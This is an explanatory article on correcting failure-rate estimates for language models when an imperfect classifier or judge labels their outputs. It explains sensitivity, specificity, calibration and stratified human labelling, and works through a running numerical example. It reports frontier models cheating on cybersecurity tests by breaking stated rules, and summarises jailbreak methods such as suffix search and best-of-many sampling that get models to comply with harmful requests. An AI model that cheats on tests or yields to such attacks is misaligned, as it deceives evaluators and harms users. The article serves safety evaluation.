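# Estimating how often a model fails when only an imperfect classifier labels its outputs

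## The quantity to estimate and the errors a classifier makes

AI developers and outside evaluators regularly publish figures for how often a language model misbehaves, for example by cheating on a test or complying with a request it should have refused. To get such a figure, they collect many of the model's outputs and count the bad ones. An output may be a single answer or a transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and did during a task. Failures in transcripts are rarely visible at a glance, and there can be a hundred thousand transcripts, too many for people to read. So a second program, usually another language model with written instructions on what to look for, labels every output, and people check a small portion of the labels.

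This second program is the classifier, also called a judge, grader, monitor or scanner. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used one to measure cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string in a simulated environment without breaking stated rules. The monitor read the model's reasoning and actions throughout each run, then labelled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI counted 67 cheating runs out of 475 (14.1%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and had tested it on cheating examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. It still described its results as lower-bound estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, also qualified its counts of cheating by AI agents.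 Its staff had confirmed every reported case, but the tool could have missed others, so NIST asked readers to treat the figures as a picture of what the tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator with two sets of data. The large set has only the classifier's labels. The small one, called the labelled sample or calibration set, has both the classifier's labels and trusted labels from people. Neither set alone gives a good estimate of the failure rate. If 2% of outputs are failures, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, but another sample could easily contain two or seven. The classifier's count over the large set varies little from one draw to the next, but the classifier's errors bias it.

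### The two-by-two table

A failure here is an output that shows the unsafe behaviour, whether or not anything detects it. The quantity to estimate is prevalence, the share of outputs in a stated population that are failures. The raw flagged share is the share of outputs that the classifier flags, before any correction. Published failure rates are often raw flagged shares.

For example, suppose an evaluator has 100,000 transcripts, of which 2,000 are failures. The prevalence is then 2%, though a real evaluator would not know this. The classifier flags 80% of the failures and leaves 97% of the other transcripts unflagged.

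| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1,600 true flags | 400 misses | 2,000 |
| Not a failure | 2,940 false flags | 95,060 correct passes | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,540 | 95,460 | 100,000 |

The two rows give the classifier's error rates. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of true failures that the classifier flags. Here it flags 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-failures that it does not flag, which is 95,060 of 98,000, or 97%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 3%.

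Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures. From the first column, it is 1,600 of 4,540, or about 35%. The classifier wrongly flags only 3% of harmless transcripts, but nearly two in three flags are wrong because harmless transcripts outnumber failures 49 to 1. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The classifier labels 96.66% of the transcripts correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would label 98% correctly.

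Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. The standard formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

With the same 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, precision would rise to about 87% at a prevalence of 20% and fall to about 5% at a prevalence of 0.2%. An evaluator who finds that 35% of one model's flags are genuine therefore cannot assume the same percentage for a model that fails more or less often. Sensitivity and specificity are, in principle, more likely to stay the same across models, because each describes how the classifier labels outputs of a given true class. They can still change in practice, for instance if a new model fails in ways that are harder to spot.

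Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity into a single number. *Youden's J Statistic* (Weisstein) defines it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one and traces it to a 1950 article by W. J. Youden on rating diagnostic tests. In the example, J is 0.80 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.77, which is also the gap between the flagging rate among failures (80%) and the flagging rate among non-failures (3%). A perfect classifier has a J of 1. A classifier with a J of 0 flags both groups at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that labels every output positive, so its raw share of positive labels is 100% whatever the true share is. A program that flags 4.54% of transcripts at random is also uninformative. It would flag about 4,540 of the 100,000, the same number as the classifier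 in the table, and would do so even if the model never failed or always failed. The total number of flags therefore can't be interpreted without some knowledge of the classifier's error rates.

J is negative when the classifier flags harmless outputs at a higher rate than failures. Such a classifier is still usable, because reversing its labels makes J positive.

Sensitivity and specificity figures borrowed from published work can mislead because they depend on which class is treated as positive. Lee and colleagues evaluate answers to questions and treat "correct" as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. For a classifier meant to detect failures, the positive class is failure, so sensitivity and specificity swap.

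### What the percentage is a percentage of

These rates mean little until the evaluator has specified which outputs count, and how. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this argument about jailbreaking, the practice of rewording a harmful request or changing a model's settings until the model complies. Researchers report the results as attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues treat such a rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They call the criterion an "oracle" because it represents the verdict a perfect adjudicator would reach. The classifier only approximates that verdict, often poorly. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Their example is to define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word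 "hibiscus", a definition that a program could check without error but that would be useless.

The next thing to specify is the unit, such as a user or a message. According to heise online's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) found signs of a problem such as psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly active users and 0.01% of messages. Both rates are correct and describe the same conversations, but the first is seven times the second. They measure signs in users, not failures of the model, but a failure rate would depend on the unit in the same way.

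Changing the unit also changes the classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, and a run of ten responses counts as a failure if any of them is flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance that a completely harmless run gets no flags is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the false-positive rate per run is about 26%. Errors within a run are probably not independent, which would make this rate lower. Still, an evaluator who measures specificity on single responses and then reports a rate per run is using the wrong specificity.

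The failure rate also depends on the population of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. One prompt in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, Chu and colleagues had found success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only one of the ten prompts in that category would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless, so the high success rates are at least partly due to the choice of prompts.

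For the same reason, a higher rate for one type of harm than for another need not mean that the model is weaker there, since one set of prompts may be easier to comply with. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison does make sense if both sets reflect what real users ask. The comparison then describes the model's behaviour in actual use.

The number of attempts can matter more than anything else on the list. In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their own jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The older method searches through 500 steps for a string to append to the request, and they generated one response per request with the final string. For their own method, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, used a scoring model to pick the most promising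 one, and counted the request as a success if that response passed the judge. So the 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses does.

Those two questions can have very different answers. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have let the older method try 392 of its 500 strings too.

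A one-shot failure rate also can't be converted into a best-of-many rate by formula, because the answer depends on how the failures are spread over prompts. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of single tries. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. With 392 tries per prompt, the first model fails at least once on 98% of prompts and the second on 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. As they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one failure in 49 tries climbed. More prompts had gone from almost no chance of failure to a small chance per try, which became a large chance over repeated tries.

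They also sampled each of Chu and colleagues' prompts 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak, and got a success rate of 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the jailbreak's design seems to have added little beyond what repeated sampling achieves.

Best-of-many is a legitimate target for estimating what a patient attacker could extract, while a one-shot rate is better suited to what an ordinary user will encounter. However, best-of-many requires a much more accurate classifier. The jailbreaking argument above assumed a perfect judge. A judge with a 3% false-positive rate and independent errors would almost certainly flag at least one of 392 harmless responses. The 2% in the invented example is a one-shot rate, since each of the 100,000 transcripts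 records one attempt and counts once.

### Earlier encounters with the problem

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in disease screening, where a cheap test is used in place of a definitive one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classic correction in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% gave an estimated prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because specificity had been measured in only 32 people without HIV.

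In the social sciences, the hidden category is more often a type of person than a disease. Latent class analysis infers these types from patterns of answers and estimates each respondent's probability of belonging to each type. Many researchers then assign everyone to their most likely class and analyse the assigned classes as if they were the true ones, a shortcut known as "classify-analyze". A respondent with an 82% chance of belonging to a class is treated as certain to belong to it. According to *Eliminating Bias in Classify-Analyze Approaches for Latent Class Analysis*, this usually makes estimated associations weaker than the true ones. Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, still found the shortcut in 73 of the 145 analyses whose method they could identify.

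Machine-learning researchers call their version "classify and count". *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a shared competition in estimating class shares, treats the method's poor accuracy as well known and notes that it gets worse as the data drift away from the training data. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, Forman (2005) treated counting as a separate goal from classifying. For example, someone may want to know how many news articles each month concern terrorism without needing to know which ones. Forman showed that a text classifier could score nearly 90% on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, and still give counts that were consistently off once the mix of articles differed from the training mix. A mediocre classifier, on the other hand, can give the right count if its false positives and false negatives balance. Forman thought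 this unlikely, and they don't balance in the table above, which has 2,940 false positives and 400 false negatives.

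## How far the raw flagged share is from the truth

True flags on failures and false flags on harmless outputs both count towards the raw flagged share, so

expected flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

In the running example, the expected flagged share is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0454, or 4.54%, more than twice the true failure rate of 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the same formula for attack success rates, and Lee and colleagues give it for the share of answers that a judge marks correct.

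The formula still holds when error rates vary from item to item, provided that sensitivity and specificity are averages over the target population. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) shows this and describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample and estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Because Pinterest is measuring a share of views, widely seen posts have to count for more in those averages. Error rates from a convenient test set may be quite different from these averages.

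### When the count is too high and when it is too low

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence turns the formula into a straight line:

expected flagged share = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence.

With the example's error rates, the flagged share is 3% for a model that never fails and rises by 0.77 percentage points for each percentage point of prevalence.

| True prevalence | Expected flagged share | Error (percentage points) |
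|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | +3.00 |
| 0.2% | 3.15% | +2.95 |
| 1% | 3.77% | +2.77 |
| 2% | 4.54% | +2.54 |
| 13.04% | 13.04% | 0 |
| 20% | 18.40% | −1.60 |
| 50% | 41.50% | −8.50 |

The errors cancel only when prevalence equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which here is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.20), or 13.04%. At that prevalence, the classifier misses about 2,609 failures and wrongly flags about 2,609 harmless transcripts, so the total is right even though one flag in five is false. The raw flagged share overstates prevalence below that point and understates it above.

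Most failures that safety evaluators look for are rare, so false positives matter far more than misses, and the raw flagged share is more often too high than too low. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that accounts for 0.1% of views. A labeller with a false-positive rate of only 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% would flag about 0.19% of views, which is 90% too high. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the result would still be 50% too high.

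Improving the classifier can make the flagged share less accurate. If the classifier in the example caught every failure instead of 80% of them, the flagged share would rise from 4.54% to 4.94%, further from the truth. Raising specificity from 97% to 99% would instead lower the share to 2.58%. Pinterest's team accordingly tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a floor on sensitivity. That is sensible for counting failures, but a team that wants to find and fix as many as possible might choose differently.

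A published rate can go from too high to too low if people check every flag and discard the false ones, as NIST's staff did with the cheating cases they reported. The remaining share is sensitivity × prevalence, or 1.6% in the example. Provided the reviewers are right, this is a lower bound on the true rate, and it is too low whenever the classifier misses any failures.

### Changes look smaller than they are

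Suppose a developer retrains the model and halves its failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The flagged share falls only from 4.54% to 3.77%, a drop of 17%. Removing every failure would take it to 3%, a drop of 34% from the original 4.54%. The number of false flags hardly changes, because there are about as many harmless transcripts as before.

In percentage points, the flagged share changes by J times the change in prevalence, so the true fall of 1 point appears as a fall of 0.77 points. This assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same after retraining. If they don't, the flagged share can change even if the failure rate doesn't. For example, if rewriting the classifier's instructions cut its false-positive rate from 3% to 2.2%, the flagged share would fall to 3.76%, almost exactly what it would be if the failures were halved.

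J can be much lower than 0.77. Fiedler (2026) measured it in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* for judges that graded answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.64 in maths and 0.18 in biology. At those values, a ten-point improvement in the smaller model's true accuracy would raise its raw score by 6.4 points in maths and 1.8 points in biology. The estimate of J for biology is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.34.

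Shrinkage also makes a real change harder to detect. The expected difference between the flagged shares is smaller, and false flags add random variation. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, an evaluator comparing raw flagged shares would need about four and a half times as many transcripts as one with perfect labels. More transcripts do solve this problem, as long as the classifier's error rates are stable.

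### Why a larger sample does not help

Sampling more transcripts does not bring the flagged share any closer to the prevalence. The usual confidence interval for a percentage accounts for chance in which transcripts were sampled, but not for wrong labels. If an evaluator flags about 4.54% of 200 transcripts, the usual 95% interval runs from 1.7% to 7.4%, which is wide enough to include the true prevalence of 2%. With 1,000 transcripts it runs from 3.2% to 5.8%, and with 100,000 from 4.4% to 4.7%. Both of these intervals exclude the true prevalence, because the interval narrows around 4.54% as the sample grows.

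Lee and colleagues simulated this for a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. For each of 21 true accuracies between 0 and 100%, they drew 10,000 test sets of 1,000 answers. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of these test sets. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 accuracies. This judge's errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, so the raw score should be accurate near there. At a true accuracy of 50%, the judge accepts 60% of answers on average, and the interval extends only about 3 points either side of the raw score. An interval that allowed for the judge's error rates contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies.

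Pinterest has seen the same limit in daily use. Its system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for the policy areas that Dobi and colleagues list. They report that in many areas, labelling quality and shifts in the mix of topics now contribute more than sampling error to day-to-day changes in the measured rate. When labelling quality is the limit, they revise the prompt and have people check selected items, since more labels from the same model would not help. Because label errors inflate the measured rate of a rare violation, they also treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the sample and sent the most influential flags to experts.

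### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the evaluator flags outputs that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold to reduce false flags also adds misses. Unless the scores separate failures from harmless outputs perfectly, no threshold eliminates both. Chouldechova and colleagues plotted the effect for a hypothetical judge with fairly good scores, and the reported success rate for a given true rate depended on the threshold.

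The two errors may well cancel at some threshold. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the example classifier's sensitivity to 60% and raises its specificity to 99.2%. At the true prevalence of 2%, the expected flagged share is then 1.98%, which is almost exactly right, but the errors cancel only at about that prevalence. If the true rate fell to 1%, the classifier would flag 1.39%, and if it rose to 4%, the classifier would flag 3.17%. To find this setting, the evaluator also needs to know the prevalence or have a set of trusted labels, and trusted labels can be used to correct the count directly. Forman's later methods for choosing thresholds, which *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) lists, look for thresholds at which a correction is stable and then still apply the correction.

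*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case of a threshold that gives the right total. The researchers ran one jailbreak, the suffix search described earlier, on two Llama models and collected 1,040 responses. The first author labelled 48 of them (4.6%) as successful attacks. One automated judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes also gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only ratings of 5, a convention in earlier work, gave 1.3%.

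The judge and the person both flagged 4.6% of responses, but they did not flag all the same ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. With equal totals, that works out at about 16 misses offset by 16 false flags. Another judge in the study, which scored responses from 0 to 10, was much less sensitive to the threshold. Its flagged share stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10, but that share was still too high by the human labels.

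### Averaging the classifier's probabilities

A hard label loses information because it counts an output with a 51% chance of being a failure the same as one with a 99% chance. Adding up the probabilities seems better. If ten transcripts each have a 30% chance of being failures, the expected number of failures is three, but a 50% threshold would flag none. The average probability equals the prevalence if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the outputs to which it gives a probability of 30% are failures.

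The calibration has to hold in the population whose prevalence the evaluator wants to estimate. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the example classifier on a balanced set, half failures and half harmless. In that set, 96% of flagged transcripts and 17% of unflagged ones are failures, so the classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.96 and 0.17. Averaging these probabilities over the 100,000 transcripts gives a prevalence of 20.7%, which is about ten times the true value and much less accurate than counting flags. Most of the excess comes from the 95,460 unflagged transcripts, which each contribute 0.17 instead of the correct 0.004.

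Calibrating probabilities on the right population makes their average match the true prevalence, but the average still understates later changes. With probabilities calibrated to a prevalence of 2%, the average probability is exactly 2%. If the true prevalence then falls to 1%, the average falls only to 1.73% without recalibration. This 13% drop is even smaller than the 17% drop in the flagged share. The old prevalence is part of every probability, so it pulls the new estimate towards the old one.

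*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also says that when class shares shift after training, a classifier's probabilities need recalibrating for the new data before anyone averages them. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* offers a way to recalibrate them, but the method relies on a correction for counts and so can't replace one. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) tested several methods that take probabilities as input and found that their estimates became less accurate and their intervals less reliable as more artificial bias was added to the probabilities.

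Safety classifiers are often badly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts or responses for harmful content. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. When classifying responses, the best model had an average error of 11.4 percentage points over four datasets. On the same datasets, two of the HarmBench classifiers, which researchers commonly use to score jailbreaks, had errors of 13.1 to 25.6 points and 15.1 to 52.5 points. Several guard models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%, whether or not their accuracy justified it.

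Newer work shows some improvement. The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) has an average calibration error of 8.75 points, but two of the strongest classifiers in the same comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, give less reliable probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate the chance that a guard's decision is right. These models were good at ranking decisions by reliability, but on unfamiliar datasets even the best of them was off by about 20 points on average.

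Averaging a classifier's scores is practically the same as counting its flags when almost every score is zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found this in a guard that reasons before answering, which put 99.8% of its scores at those two values. A guard that gave only a label did much better, with a calibration error of 4.3 points that a simple adjustment cut to 1.5. Even 1.5 points could be a serious error when the prevalence is 2%.

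### How large classifier errors are in safety work

The example's classifier is better than many real ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, a jailbreaking benchmark. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as the truth. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this task. The other three were general chat models given a short instruction to decide whether the response complied with the request.

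Gao reports precision and sensitivity. Together with the counts of true positives, these imply that 270 of the responses (45%) were harmful. The remaining figures below are calculated from the same numbers.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Flagged share (truth: 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 0.52 | 36% |
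| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.05 | 3% |

The same responses produce a success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so larger models with better prompts may miss much less. The dedicated classifier also had an advantage because its developers had built this dataset to validate it.

The classifier's 53% looks fairly close to the true 45%, mainly because harmful responses were so common. If only 2% of responses were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 17.6%, almost nine times the true share. Phi-3.5-mini would flag 13.6% and Qwen2.5-7B about 1.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's figure would be the closest of the three to the truth, even though it misses more than four in five harmful responses.

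Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes a similar adjustment. This has the same effect as having people discard the false flags. It works for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%, because that classifier misses so few failures. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9% but doesn't correct for missed failures, which are the main problem. The precision must also be measured on the same population as the rate. In an audit of a different judge, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found an overall accuracy of 88% but a precision of only about 60% on adversarial prompts.

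A classifier's error rates don't always carry over from one dataset to another. On a test set that included 100 harmless examples, *JailbreakBench* (2024) found a false-positive rate of 26.8% for the HarmBench classifier, compared with 16% in Gao's data. Wan and colleagues' HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged only 6 of 992 harmless responses but missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks, a sensitivity of 56%. On one of the two target models, 14 of the classifier's 16 misses were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Some of these differences may be disagreements about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues had a single annotator and present the labels as one explicit reference point, which another annotator might dispute.

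Their results also show that the total number of flags is a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 45 other responses, so it flagged 58 in total. Llama Guard 3 missed only three and wrongly flagged 20, so it flagged 65. The moderation tool's total is closer to the true 48, although more than three-quarters of its flags are false.

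In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports how often each succeeds. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators follow fixed rules, such as searching for refusal phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, collected about 23,000 responses, and had the language model Grok-4.1 judge them too. Garak's evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories. They disagreed on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one, called Misleading.

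Disagreement alone does not show which evaluator is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference for the 22 categories. Garak's evaluators matched GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses, and Grok-4.1 matched it on 89%. Garak's fixed rules still did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories. For instance, they matched the reference on 88% of responses in a test of whether models reproduce memorised text, compared with 79% for Grok-4.1.

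Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the evaluator. This is better read as a limit on how far a rate could move. They calculated the range for each attack by taking the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and the reference model disagreed, then adding it to the reported rate and subtracting it. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, one of the researchers checked the reference model, GPT-5.2, by labelling 200 responses by hand, and disagreed with it on 14 (7%). Ten were false positives and four were misses, so the model's count was too high by six responses, or 3 percentage points.

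## Choosing which outputs people should label

To correct the classifier's count of failures, an evaluator needs trusted labels for some of the outputs, and reading agent transcripts is slow. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that some evaluations now use 100 million to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) per task. People can label only a small share of these outputs, and which ones the evaluator chooses determines which of the classifier's errors they will find.

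Suppose the evaluator in the running example can have people label up to 5,000 transcripts. They could choose transcripts at random, choose only those the classifier flagged, or sample flagged and unflagged ones at different known rates. Some evaluators instead split their labels between known failures and known non-failures, which suits a correction based on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

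### A random sample

A random sample of 5,000 transcripts would contain about 100 failures. The share that people label as failures estimates prevalence without using the classifier. The evaluator could expect an estimate of about 2%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000), or 0.39 percentage points.

The same labels also provide an estimate of the classifier's sensitivity. The classifier would flag about 80 of the 100 failures, so its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, give or take 8 points. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed positives for a usable estimate of sensitivity, and calculate that finding them means reading about 1,000 transcripts when prevalence is 10%. At a prevalence of 2%, it means reading 5,000 transcripts.

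Most of that reading is uneventful. About 4,750 of the 5,000 labels would go to harmless transcripts that the classifier had already passed.

### Checking only the flags

Labeling only the flagged transcripts would tell the evaluator the classifier's precision, but the estimated prevalence would still be the 1.6% floor, because it omits the 400 failures the classifier missed. The option is appealing because about one in three flagged transcripts is a failure and the budget covers all 4,540 of them.

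These labels cannot show how far the floor is from the true prevalence. They divide the first column of the two-by-two table into 1,600 true flags and 2,940 false ones, but leave the second column as a single total of 95,460. The labels would be the same whether that second column contained no failures (sensitivity 100%, prevalence 1.6%) or 1,600 (sensitivity 50%, prevalence 3.2%). The margin of error doesn't account for these missed failures either. An evaluator who labelled only 1,000 of the flags would report 1.6% ± 0.13 percentage points, a range that excludes the true prevalence of 2%.

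Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone with a normal screening result, so most confirmed diagnoses come from people who tested positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method to correct for this bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with 500 invented patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

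The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans were ill, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans was ill, which implies 50 cases among all 400. Sensitivity therefore falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

Precision needs no such correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets checked, but can become biased when other information also affects the choice. For instance, reviewers who open unflagged transcripts because the titles look suspicious will probably find more failures than if they chose at random, and scaling up their findings would overstate how many failures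 the classifier missed.

Safety researchers have good reasons to label only the outputs that a classifier flags. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. Most jailbreak attempts fail, and one of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling the unflagged responses would mostly have confirmed refusals.

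People labelled 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged and rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five flags were false. Schwinn and colleagues print the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these are swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6% of 6,642. Their description of the ratings supports the counts. They used a five-level scale on which levels 3 to 5 count as harmful, and each level had fewer responses than the one below it, so the top three levels could not have held 78% of the responses.

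The researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The rescaling can show how much false flags inflate each attack's rate. As with Gao's judges, it does not correct for misses, so it can't give an attack's true success rate or reliably rank the attacks. If the judge caught 90% of one attack's successes and 45% of another's, the second would appear half as successful after rescaling, even if the true rates were equal.

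Evaluators usually count a request as a success for the attacker if any response to it is flagged, but precision is the chance that a single flagged response is harmful. If a request has five flagged responses, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 70%. Multiplying the number of such requests by 22% would therefore greatly underestimate the attacker's successes. Schwinn and colleagues also calculate this kind of probability, and recommend collecting several flagged responses per request.

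Checking only flagged responses also affects the paper's main finding, that judges do little better than chance. The researchers tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless. StrongREJECT had flagged all of them, so the test left out the plain refusals that most judges get right. In the running example, a second copy of the classifier would flag all 4,540 flagged transcripts again. It would score exactly 50% on a balanced selection from them, although it labels 96.66% of all transcripts correctly. The four judges' low scores show that they are poor at catching StrongREJECT's false positives, but don't measure their accuracy on everything an attack produces.

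### Labelling both groups at different rates

Every failure is either flagged or unflagged, so

prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × failure rate among the unflagged.

In the example, this is 0.0454 × 0.3524 + 0.9546 × 0.0042 = 0.016 + 0.004, or 2%. Each group's share of the outputs comes from the classifier's labels, and people estimate its failure rate by labelling a random sample of any size from it. This method is called the two-stratum estimator, where a stratum is a group that the evaluator samples separately. It uses the same arithmetic as the Begg and Greenes correction, but estimates prevalence instead of sensitivity.

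To find the margin of error, write f for the flagged share, P for precision and m for the failure rate among the unflagged. Suppose people label a flagged and b unflagged transcripts out of N in total. Each labelled rate has the usual variance of a proportion, such as P(1 − P)/a for precision. Multiplying a rate by its group's share multiplies its variance by the square of that share. Because the two samples are independent, their variances add:

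variance = f² P(1 − P)/a + (1 − f)² m(1 − m)/b + (P − m)² f(1 − f)/N.

The last term accounts for random variation in the flagged share, since another 100,000 transcripts from the same model would contain slightly more or fewer flags. With 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged labels, the three terms are about 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. The square root of their sum is 0.0012, so the 95% margin is ±0.24 percentage points. A random sample would need about 13,300 labels to get the same margin.

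| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 4,773 | ±0.34 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | ±0.24 |
| 1,300 | 3,700 | ±0.24 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | ±0.26 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | ±0.39 |

The first row has the same mix as a typical random sample, but its margin is smaller than ±0.39 because the formula uses the flagged share of all 100,000 transcripts rather than that of the 5,000 labelled ones. Chen and colleagues start from the same idea in looking for the most efficient estimate from a random labelled sample.

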